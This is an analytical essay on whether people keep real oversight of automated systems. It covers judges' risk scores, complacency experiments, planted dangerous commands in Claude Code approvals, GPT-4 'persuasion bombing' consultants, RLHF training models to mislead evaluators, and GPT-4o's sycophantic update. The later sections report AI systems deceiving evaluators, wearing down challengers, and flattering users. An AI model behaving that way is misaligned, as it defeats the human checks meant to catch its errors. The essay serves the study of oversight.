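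This is better evidence about supervision than an acceptance rate, because it shows whether workers overrode the scores when they needed to. It does not show that they noticed every error or stayed as attentive in later years. The setting also made errors easier to catch, because a worker who has just heard a caller describe a child's situation, and can look up the family's history, has good reasons to doubt a score that does not fit.

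### What decides the direction

The judges in Kentucky and Virginia had several advantages over the Polish clerks, including being used to deciding for themselves. Judges also override human advice. *Judging Risk*, a law review article, cites a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from pretrial staff's recommendations for release as much as 66 percent of the time. Frequent overrides of a risk score may therefore have as much to do with the judges as with the algorithm.

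Overruling the tool was also easy. In Kentucky, a judge could do it with a few words on the phone. Virginia's judges had to justify in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, but the diversion recommendation only added a lighter option to the sentences the guidelines already permitted. A judge could ignore it and impose the ordinary sentence without explanation. From 2009, the legislature formally considered judges' compliance with the guidelines when deciding whether to reappoint them, but this gave judges no reason to follow the diversion recommendation in particular.

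In Virginia, some court staff may have skipped the tool rather than overriding it. Only about 70 percent of offenders who appeared eligible for the nonviolent score received one. Limits in the data explain part of the shortfall, but the state's sentencing commission told Stevenson and Doleac that staff were less likely to complete the assessment when a prosecutor had already negotiated a specific sentence.

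Officials also need a reason to disagree. Virginia's judges preferred leniency towards the young, and Allegheny's workers had their own knowledge of a family. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024), an ethnographic study of pretrial officers, traces overrides to personal, professional and organizational dynamics. Officials may return to their own judgement because it is better or because they are attached to it, so an override does not necessarily correct an error by the tool.

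The evidence doesn't show how much each condition matters. Judges differ from job-centre clerks in independence, workload, information and exposure to blame all at once, and the tools and countries differ too. The Allegheny case shows that needing a supervisor's approval does not always prevent sensible overrides. The immigration case suggests that lack of independence may be enough to eliminate overrides, but the officers' agreement with the agency's policy could also explain some of that. At most, the studies support the prediction that reversion is more likely where officials have their own information and aims, can easily overrule the system, and won't suffer for doing so.

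Reversion began within a few years of the score's introduction in Virginia, and in Kentucky it removed more than half of the law's initial effect in less than five years. By contrast, officials in the Dutch student-grant department lost their real authority over almost two decades. A forecast that people would slowly but steadily yield to automation would have been wrong about Virginia and Kentucky, even for the first few years.

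### When the system also does the work

An official who is given a risk score still has to make the decision herself. A Kentucky judge decides about bail in a few minutes with or without the score, so returning to her old habits takes almost no extra work. A clerk who stops using an AI agent has to read the file, write to employers and book the training course herself. An official who thinks her own decisions are slightly better than the system's may therefore disregard a score that saves her two minutes but keep using an agent that saves her two hours.

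An agent could also remove much of the information that officials relied on when they disagreed. If the agent interviews the unemployed person and summarizes the file, the clerk knows mainly what the agent reports. An omission in the summary would then affect both the agent's proposal and her review of it. She could still disagree because her aims differ, as Virginia's judges did, but she might not learn that the person was only 19 unless the agent included it.

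Albright found that a default had a substantial effect even though judges could reject it in a few words. An agent that proceeds unless someone stops it has an even stronger default. Much of the effect of Kentucky's default faded over time, but judges there could reconsider it with each new defendant. A user who has given an agent standing permission to act may not have to decide again.

The other conditions could make people rely on agents more or less. Many people who use agents at work will have managers who set their targets and can question their choices, which makes them more like Polish clerks than American judges. They would therefore be more likely to accept nearly all of an agent's work from the start. But an agent's mistakes can embarrass its user in ways that a score cannot, for example when it sends a client a letter full of errors. Having to apologize for that is a strong reason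 to take the task back, so reversion could be more abrupt than it was among judges.

These studies weaken the lower-bound position because authority in Kentucky and Virginia moved back to the judges after the initial change. If those courts set the lower bound, the prediction is compatible with no lasting drift. A defender would have to show that workplaces with AI agents are more like the Dutch grants department than an American courtroom. An agent's approval rate would not be enough to show this, because users might approve its actions either because they agree with them or because they have stopped checking.

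## Experiments on people who supervise automation

Approval rates in office records are hard to interpret because the records rarely show which of a system's outputs were wrong. In experiments, researchers can plant errors and count how many of them people catch. They can also give one group a better system than another and compare how much each group checks. If checking fell steadily as older systems improved, forecasters would have some reason to extend the trend to capable AI. Without such a trend, the experiments would show only that people often miss errors.

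A system can improve by being right more often or by taking over more of the work. Experiments on these two kinds of improvement have had different results.

### Constant and variable reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people run a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions but missed some. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant group caught substantially fewer of the malfunctions the routine missed than people in the switching group did.

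*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report by the same group, describes in more detail an experiment of this kind with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The routine corrected 14 of them at high reliability and 9 at low reliability, and left the rest for the person. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved and press a key. The researchers had warned everyone that the routine was imperfect, but had also told them to focus on steering and fuel.

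People whose automated routine varied in accuracy were soon catching more than 80 percent of the malfunctions it missed, while the rate stayed low for people whose routine had constant accuracy. Among those with a constant routine, it made no significant difference whether the routine caught 87.5 percent of malfunctions or only 56.25 percent. If high accuracy made people stop checking, those with the less accurate routine should have checked more. This suggests that the routine's consistency, rather than its accuracy, made people complacent.

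The lack of feedback may help explain this. When a participant missed a malfunction, the program corrected it after ten seconds without notifying them. Someone who had stopped looking at the gauges could therefore keep believing the routine worked well, however often it failed. People in many offices also never hear about the errors they let through.

However, the comparison between the two constant routines is weak evidence that accuracy doesn't matter. If the groups were of equal size, each had only six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Even the more accurate routine failed to detect one malfunction in eight. The researchers thought complacency could also cause trouble with a routine that was 99 percent reliable, but they didn't test one.

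The results for the variable routine give only limited support to the idea that erratic AI would keep its supervisors alert, because for half the time that routine missed 7 out of 16 malfunctions. People would probably soon stop using an agent that failed so often, and one that failed rarely might not keep them alert.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh also found that people who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability. Complacency appeared only when other tasks competed for attention, which fits the economic model of checking. The effect should therefore carry over more to people who supervise AI alongside other work, such as an engineer who supervises five agents while writing her own code, than to an inspector whose only job is to review an agent's payments.

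### More automation and worse failures

Other researchers varied how much of a task the automation performed. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarizes a meta-analysis that most of the same researchers published in 2014, covering 18 such experiments. "DOA" stands for degree of automation. At a low degree, a hospital system might only highlight a patient's abnormal symptoms. At higher degrees, it might suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or administer the drug through a pump. The lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, is the prediction that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the system works and worsens it when the system fails.

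The experiments measured performance in so many ways that the researchers could not average the results directly. Instead, they ranked the systems in each experiment twice, once by degree of automation and once by how well people performed with them. They calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree. Tau is 1 if performance improves with every increase in automation, −1 if performance worsens with every increase, and around 0 if there is no consistent pattern.

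| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

This trend within the old evidence runs in the direction the lower-bound position predicts. But a ranking leaves out the size of each difference, so the averages support at most a forecast that people would do worse with a system that did still more of the work. They can't show how much worse.

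The breakdown measure also doesn't match most supervision of AI. In those experiments the automation stopped working altogether, and people had to take over by hand. An AI agent is more likely to make a plausible mistake and carry on, which gives its supervisor no signal to step in. The researchers counted failures to notice wrong advice under awareness, where the results were more mixed. Five experiments found less awareness with more automation, four found no effect, and two found an improvement.

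Six of the experiments compared systems that only gather or interpret information with systems that also choose what to do. Their average tau was +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. A sharp drop once systems start choosing actions would be a problem for anyone who has to take over from an AI agent, since agents both choose and carry out actions. But judging by the individual results, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, which is too few to establish the level of automation at which the drop begins.

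Findings about partly automated driving are also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some studies found unsuitable levels of mental workload when the system was on, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, so professionals might respond differently. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested this with licensed operating crews, who carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Contrary to the lumberjack prediction, the crews' awareness of the situation increased with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance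 after a failure did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test, mainly because the automation never failed. The crews used software that guided them through tests of the plant's pressure-relief system. In the failure scenarios, a valve did not close, but the software kept working. It could well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, so its benefits would not contradict the lumberjack effect.

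This objection matters a great deal for AI because someone who supervises an agent has to notice when the agent itself has gone wrong, which the crews never had to do. The simulator result is relevant to a different use of AI, in which a reliable assistant helps an expert handle problems that arise elsewhere.

Wickens and colleagues also criticized how Jamieson and Skraaning measured awareness. Operators rated how important various plant readings were, but someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure. With eight crews in each condition, it might also have missed real differences. Wickens and colleagues thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had given too little weight to the crews' own ratings, which did match the lumberjack prediction.

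In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their sceptical conclusion. The criticisms do make the simulator study weak evidence that professionals are immune, but they don't show that professionals are affected. Wickens and colleagues concede that the meta-analysis included few real operators in complex settings and call its relevance to such settings an open question.

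In a response to another researcher, David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning give a more general reason for their scepticism. They argue that simple and complex technological systems differ in kind, and they doubt that anyone can deduce performance in a complex system from earlier data. If they are right, nobody can use experiments on students watching gauges to predict how engineers will supervise AI. But the argument applies equally to their own reassuring result, since an AI agent that works across a company's systems has little in common with procedure software in a control room.

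### Recruiters and civil servants

Of these studies, Dell'Acqua's field experiment comes closest to directly testing whether a better AI reduces checking. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the CVs, were more likely to select the recommended candidate automatically, and made less accurate assessments. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect, which suggests that professional skill doesn't prevent this problem if people don't apply it.

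Unlike in the gauge experiment, the quality of the system did matter here, possibly because recruiters can compare a recommendation with the CV and so learn how good the AI is. The recruiters with the worse AI also improved over time, because they learned how to work with it. However, a comparison of two imperfect systems can't show whether checking keeps falling as AI improves further. It might level off, or fall abruptly once a check no longer seems worth the effort.

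*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands on whether people making decisions for public bodies would follow a prediction despite warning signs from other sources. Some participants believed that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Automation bias would lead participants to follow the algorithm more often than the expert.

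Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias by checking whether people were more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than from a human expert. They found no such bias in a first experiment with 605 people or a second with 904. But in the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that agreed with a stereotype about a social group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. They call this selective adherence. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which an algorithm had contributed to discrimination. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discriminatory bias.

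These results don't show that people check algorithms carefully, because participants could have trusted the algorithm and the expert equally but trusted both too much. The participants also made hypothetical decisions about a system they had never used. Complacency develops as people watch a system succeed while they are busy with other things, so a survey is unlikely to detect it.

Selective adherence is another reason why a high acceptance rate need not mean that officials have lost authority. An official who accepts a computed prediction because it confirms a stereotype is still following her own beliefs. She can now also attribute her prejudice to a score that looks neutral, much as some Virginia judges cited low scores to justify leniency.

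### Approving the commands of an AI agent

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar test with an AI agent. Claude Code writes and runs software, and in its manual mode it asks the user to approve its actions. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

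The testers stopped the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. They stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. This decline is what one would expect if the lower-bound position is correct, since each harmless request gives the tester another reason to expect the next one to be harmless.

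But the low catch rate was mostly there from the beginning. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83 of every 100 dangerous commands, so their approval was a poor safeguard before any delegation drift could occur.

The later decline may also overstate how much individual testers changed. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have approved quickly from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the planted command at random, and even random placement would not fix this problem if slower testers never reached the later positions. Planting several commands in each session would show more clearly whether individuals changed, although people might become suspicious after the first.

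The testers were also working in a test environment instead of on their own code, so the loss from a missed error, in terms of the earlier model, was close to zero for them. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the command. But she may have approved thousands of safe requests in previous months, which would give her less reason.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and used the experiment to support replacing most approval requests with an automated checker, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly. The experiment also didn't vary the quality of the agent. It therefore extends the old finding about inattentive supervisors to a current AI agent, but doesn't show whether people check less as agents get better.

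The same data can be used to estimate how much a person would add to the automated checker, which blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. Testers stopped 137 of those 937, or about 15 percent. Of the 116 commands that the checker let through, testers stopped only 6, or about 5 percent. They therefore did worse on the commands where a second reviewer would have been most useful. This is the positive covariance in Ghanem's formula, although he expected people to be more independent of an AI system than another AI would be.

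Six cases are too few for a precise estimate. The testers also reviewed every request, not only the ones the checker was unsure about, and they might have read more carefully if they'd had fewer to read. Still, an organization that adds a human approver to an automated checker can't assume that the approver will catch as large a share of what the checker misses as they catch on average.

### Hours in a laboratory and years in an organization

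People in these experiments supervised a system for a few hours at most, or made a single decision. When they checked less towards the end of a session, they may have been tired or may have come to trust the system. Tiredness passes overnight but trust can build up over weeks, so a researcher could tell them apart by measuring how many errors the same people catch at the start of their working day over several months. If that number kept falling, tiredness within a session could not explain the decline.

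If an experiment on a risk score in Virginia had lasted only a few weeks, it would probably have found that judges took the score seriously, and it would have ended before they began to disregard it. Short experiments can therefore be wrong about the direction of drift as well as its speed. They usually measure how people respond to a new system, when training is fresh and users have had little chance to compare its advice with outcomes.

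Experimenters also hold constant conditions that organizations change. A manager who sees that reviewers approve almost everything may halve the number of reviewers, leaving each with twice as many cases and even less time to check each one. After a serious error, the manager may require two signatures. Participants in an experiment can't lobby for a different system or hand the work to a contractor, and nobody loses a job because the automation performs well.

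An experiment that randomized whole offices could also measure changes in staffing and approval rules, which may matter more than any individual's attention. A company could give some offices a more accurate agent and others a less accurate one for a year, then plant the same errors in both agents' work. This would be expensive, and the company might be unwilling to give half its offices a worse tool for that long.

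### Whether people keep the skills to take over

People can take authority back from a system only if someone can still do the work. Ten minutes of automation doesn't seem to harm that ability. In another experiment in the 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues, 18 adults repeatedly did a set of simulated flight tasks by hand, handed one task over to automation for ten minutes, and then took it back. A comparison group of six had no automation. The researchers found no sustained loss of performance on the return to manual control, but cautioned that longer periods of automation might have a different effect.

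Airline pilots work with automation for years. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' skills in scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step, and recognizing instrument failures.

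This pattern is discouraging for AI, which mainly takes over thinking. A clerk whose agent reads the files and plans each case may still be able to conduct an interview but get worse at judging which facts matter to the decision. However, the pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on also did worse on the mental tasks. Casner and colleagues concluded that people may keep these skills if they stay actively engaged in supervising. An organization could therefore preserve some of its ability to take over by changing how people supervise, without giving up the automation.

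The study can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them before they began using automation. The association with mind-wandering might also have arisen because pilots who were weaker at the mental tasks found it harder to stay engaged.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors began using AI that highlights possible growths during bowel examinations. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after.

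If the AI caused this decline, it reduced doctors' unassisted detection rate by about a fifth within months. That would be much faster than the loss of discretion among Dutch grant officials, which took decades, and would suggest that even experienced professionals can quickly come to depend on a system they use only some of the time.

But the study was observational, and critics have proposed other explanations. The centres performed 1,382 examinations after the AI arrived, compared with 795 before, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The centres randomly assigned examinations, by date, to be done with or without AI, but only after the AI arrived. The comparison between the two periods was therefore not randomized, and the later patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, also below the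 rate before the AI arrived. Unless the AI made doctors worse even while they were using it, something else had probably changed, such as the patients or the workload.

A lower detection rate could also reflect a change of habit rather than a loss of skill. Doctors used to a highlighted screen might search less thoroughly without the highlights, but still recognize an adenoma if they looked at it. A few weeks without the AI, or a reminder to search as before, might then restore the old rate. If they had lost the ability to recognize adenomas, they would need retraining. The study did not follow the doctors through a long period without AI, so its results don't show whether the change was easily reversed or lasting.

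The pilots and doctors in these studies had also learned their work before they relied on automation. People who train with a capable AI system from their first day may never acquire the skill that older staff risk losing. If an organization switched the system off, the older staff could teach everyone else, but only until they retired.

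## Experiments with AI that argues and AI that learns from approval

The automation in most of these experiments could not respond to a supervisor's doubts, and it behaved the same way whether or not she trusted it. Current AI systems can respond to doubts, and developers train them partly on whether people approve of their output. On the lower-bound position, both differences add to the pressure towards drift. Researchers have begun to test how these differences affect people, though mostly in single sessions.

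### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues. The consultants used GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. In many of the 4,339 prompts the researchers logged, the consultants asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify a suggestion. The researchers classified the persuasive tactics in its replies.

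When a consultant first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support it. If the consultant persisted, the replies became apologetic and flattering and promised more effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further questions brought a wider mix of tactics, which the researchers sorted into Aristotle's three kinds of appeal. GPT-4 appealed to credibility by, for example, apologizing for an error while presenting it as minor. It appealed to logic by citing precise-looking figures, and to emotion by telling the consultant that she was right or describing the work as something "we" were doing. The researchers call this escalation "persuasion bombing". Because the consultants' checking prompted it, a conscientious reviewer would encounter more of it than a careless one.

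However, the classification covers what GPT-4 wrote, and the effect on the consultants is less clear. Randazzo says people end up persuaded or worn down until they accept the output, but Walsh doesn't report how many accepted a wrong recommendation after challenging it. To measure the effect of the rhetoric, the researchers would also need a comparison group whose AI gave short, neutral answers.

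Downes, a writer on education technology, points out that GPT-4 is an old model and doubts that the task has a correct answer. He adds that a business student might also defend her approach against a professor. If more than one brand was a defensible investment, GPT-4's answer contained no obvious error, and its persistence in defending that answer would be less worrying.

The size of the study is also uncertain. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244 consultants instead of 72. Perhaps 244 people used GPT-4 and 72 of them tried to validate its output. If so, seven in ten never challenged it, and their failure to challenge it would matter more for supervision than the rhetoric GPT-4 used on the others.

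### What a reviewer learns from asking

Asking a system whether it is sure helps a reviewer only if its answers tend to differ between right and wrong outputs. Suppose 5 percent of a system's outputs are wrong. If it stands by 90 percent of its right outputs and 90 percent of its wrong ones, the chance of an error is still 5 percent whichever answer it gives.

Now suppose the AI stands by 90 percent of its right outputs but only 30 percent of its wrong ones. About 1.7 percent of the outputs it stands by are then wrong, compared with about 27 percent of those it withdraws. The reviewer can concentrate on the withdrawn outputs, which make up 13 percent of the total.

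A system that concedes to every objection is therefore as uninformative as one that never concedes. GPT-4 showed some of both faults when it agreed with the consultants' criticism but kept its recommendation. Researchers could test whether dialogue helps supervision by planting errors and counting how often a system stands by its correct and incorrect outputs.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

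Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured changes of mind directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In three experiments, people in an online survey rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

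The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The most persuasive people in each expert group could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement they produced (points) | AI's advantage over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
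| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In a fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for conversations with canvassers from a fundraising firm.

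The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues then invited 43 of the debaters back for eight hours of coaching. The debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching didn't significantly improve their results. But when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and message length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

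The limit also reduced the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People had almost no ability to notice inaccuracy, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false was nearly unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

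### From strangers to supervisors

A supervisor should be better protected than these participants because she is responsible for the result, may know the subject well, and can often look up whether a claim is true. Participants gave an opinion on a policy or spent a bonus of £1, so they had little or nothing to lose from a mistake.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 points among people who knew more. Knowledge reduced the advantage, but not by much. The better-informed participants were members of the public, not specialists, and an engineer who wrote the software under review might be much harder to persuade.

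The researchers also instructed the AI to persuade, which few employers would do with an agent whose work they want people to check. The study of consultants suggests that a model may defend its output without being told to, although this evidence comes from only one older model. A supervisor would also know she was dealing with an AI. That might make her more sceptical, but Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

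The effects on opinion mostly wore off. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decay matters a great deal for an election months away, but it does little to protect a supervisor who approves a payment during the conversation, because the money is gone by the time she changes her mind.

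Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power found in studies has not carried over to the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects that ability to be harder to turn into influence there. One reason for their caution is that campaigns have trouble getting voters to spend 14 minutes reading political messages. This is less relevant to supervision, because an employer pays a supervisor to read what an agent writes.

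Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. For a busy supervisor, the distinction depends partly on time. Suppose she has half an hour to check a report and needs two minutes to verify each claim. She can verify all 12 claims in a short report, which takes 24 minutes, but fewer than half of the 37 claims in a long one, which would take 74. A long report can therefore make a proper check take longer even if every claim in it is true.

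The studies of persuasion give good reason to think that argument can change what people decide, but weaker reason to think that it would change a responsible supervisor's decision by a similar amount. They also don't compare recommendations that come with an argument to the same recommendations without one. This is the comparison that matters most for older automation, because judges in Kentucky changed their decisions in response to a recommendation that came with no argument. To measure what argument adds, researchers would have to make this comparison with supervisors.

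### Three processes called learning

When people say an AI system learns, they may mean that it remembers earlier exchanges, that its developer has retrained it on feedback, or that a new version has replaced it, and each of these affects a supervisor differently.

Memory changes an agent's behaviour within a task or across one user's conversations, without changing the underlying model. For example, an agent that has saved a note that its supervisor prefers short summaries will write differently the next day. The supervisor's colleague may see different behaviour from the same product, so the two of them can't simply share what they have learned about its mistakes.

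Retraining changes the model itself. A developer collects feedback, such as users' ratings, and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. Many models stay fixed between these updates, so a supervisor's correction may not affect the model until the developer next retrains it, and may never affect it if the developer doesn't use the correction in training.

A new version of an AI system may combine retraining with many other changes. The supervisor's experience of the old version can suddenly become misleading, even if her own work hasn't changed. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released five major updates to GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4, in about a year, all aimed at personality and helpfulness.

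Agencies revised their older systems too, as Virginia and Spain did with their risk scores, so the contrast with capable AI is one of degree. A revision to a points formula is also easier to explain to its users, since an agency can list which facts now earn more points. A developer may know everything that went into a new version of a language model and still be unable to list how its behaviour will differ.

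### Training a model on human approval

Learning makes supervision easier if the system learns to avoid errors, and harder if it learns to avoid detection. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), could teach a model to avoid detection. In RLHF, developers collect people's judgements of a model's outputs and usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. They then adjust the first model to score well with the reward model. This training rewards outputs that people approve of, which are not always correct.

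The researchers trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a given problem. For the story questions, the researchers used two reward models, one that imitated human judgements on that task and one based on general preferences among chatbot responses. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests on average.

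Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output was produced before or after the training. The table gives the share of all outputs they misjudged and the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs they did not lean towards calling correct.

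| Task and training signal | Misjudged, before → after training | Catch rate, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after the training, although the models were barely more accurate. Wrong answers to the story questions now came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Incorrect programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

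Complacency does not explain the decline. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the story questions before and after the model's training. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. A manager who monitored time spent per case would have found nothing wrong, even though the catch rate had fallen by 18 to 24 percentage points.

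When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead of for winning approval, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. The danger therefore came from what the models were rewarded for. An employer could reduce it by training on audited outcomes rather than supervisors' approvals, but would have to pay for the audits.

### A dispute over the missing story

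Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind these results. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model processes), but the training program cut them off after fewer than 500. In 86 to 88 percent of cases, the shortened text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the facts.

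The critics repeated the training for one of the three settings, the story questions with the general reward model. They used a newer model, gave both models the full story, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they withheld the full story again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The original result may therefore also have depended on other details of the setup.

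They also found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut short. A limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, which would be harder for people to read whatever reward was used.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. In the original study, evaluators did miss more errors after the models were trained. The critics don't dispute that optimizing for approval can give a model an incentive to mislead, but they question whether ordinary RLHF would produce a model that misleads people this much. The drop in catch rates is therefore a poor guide to current systems, which are also far more capable than the models Wen and colleagues trained.

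The criticism does help identify when the danger is greatest, which is when the reward model never sees the story. Such a model resembles a supervisor who approves an agent's proposal from its summary without opening the file, so her approval depends on how the proposal reads. If a developer retrained the agent on many such approvals, it could learn to write convincing summaries without becoming more accurate. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a theoretical paper on RLHF, calls one such failure "deceptive inflation", in which performance looks better than it is.

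This would connect the two parts of the lower-bound argument. Supervisors who check less give less informative approvals, and training on those approvals makes errors harder to find, which gives supervisors even less reason to check. The mechanism is plausible, but the experiments show only parts of it. If supervisors do open the files, the same kind of training could improve the agent, as it did when the critics restored the missing stories.

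### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o involved all three kinds of learning in a deployed product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company introduced an update that made the model markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It also found that memory of earlier conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory increased it in general. The changes reached users as a new version when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

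Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

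OpenAI's managers explicitly chose to launch, so the decision was not drift. But approval misled the company twice, first as a training signal and then as evidence that the training had worked. The expert testers resemble the compliance officers in the Robodebt case, who noticed a problem but could not stop the launch. OpenAI has since said it will treat such problems as a reason to block a release, even when other measures look good.

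Sycophancy affects supervision differently from the persistence the consultants encountered. A supervisor who suggests a plan to a sycophantic agent gets her own opinion back with added reasons. She appears to keep her authority, and might even feel more in control, but she loses an independent assessment. Because the agent rarely disagrees with her, she also rarely has reason to override it.

OpenAI recognized the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Governments, by contrast, took years to end the Polish profiling system and Robodebt. A faulty central update can reach all users at once, but the company that controls the model can also withdraw it just as widely.

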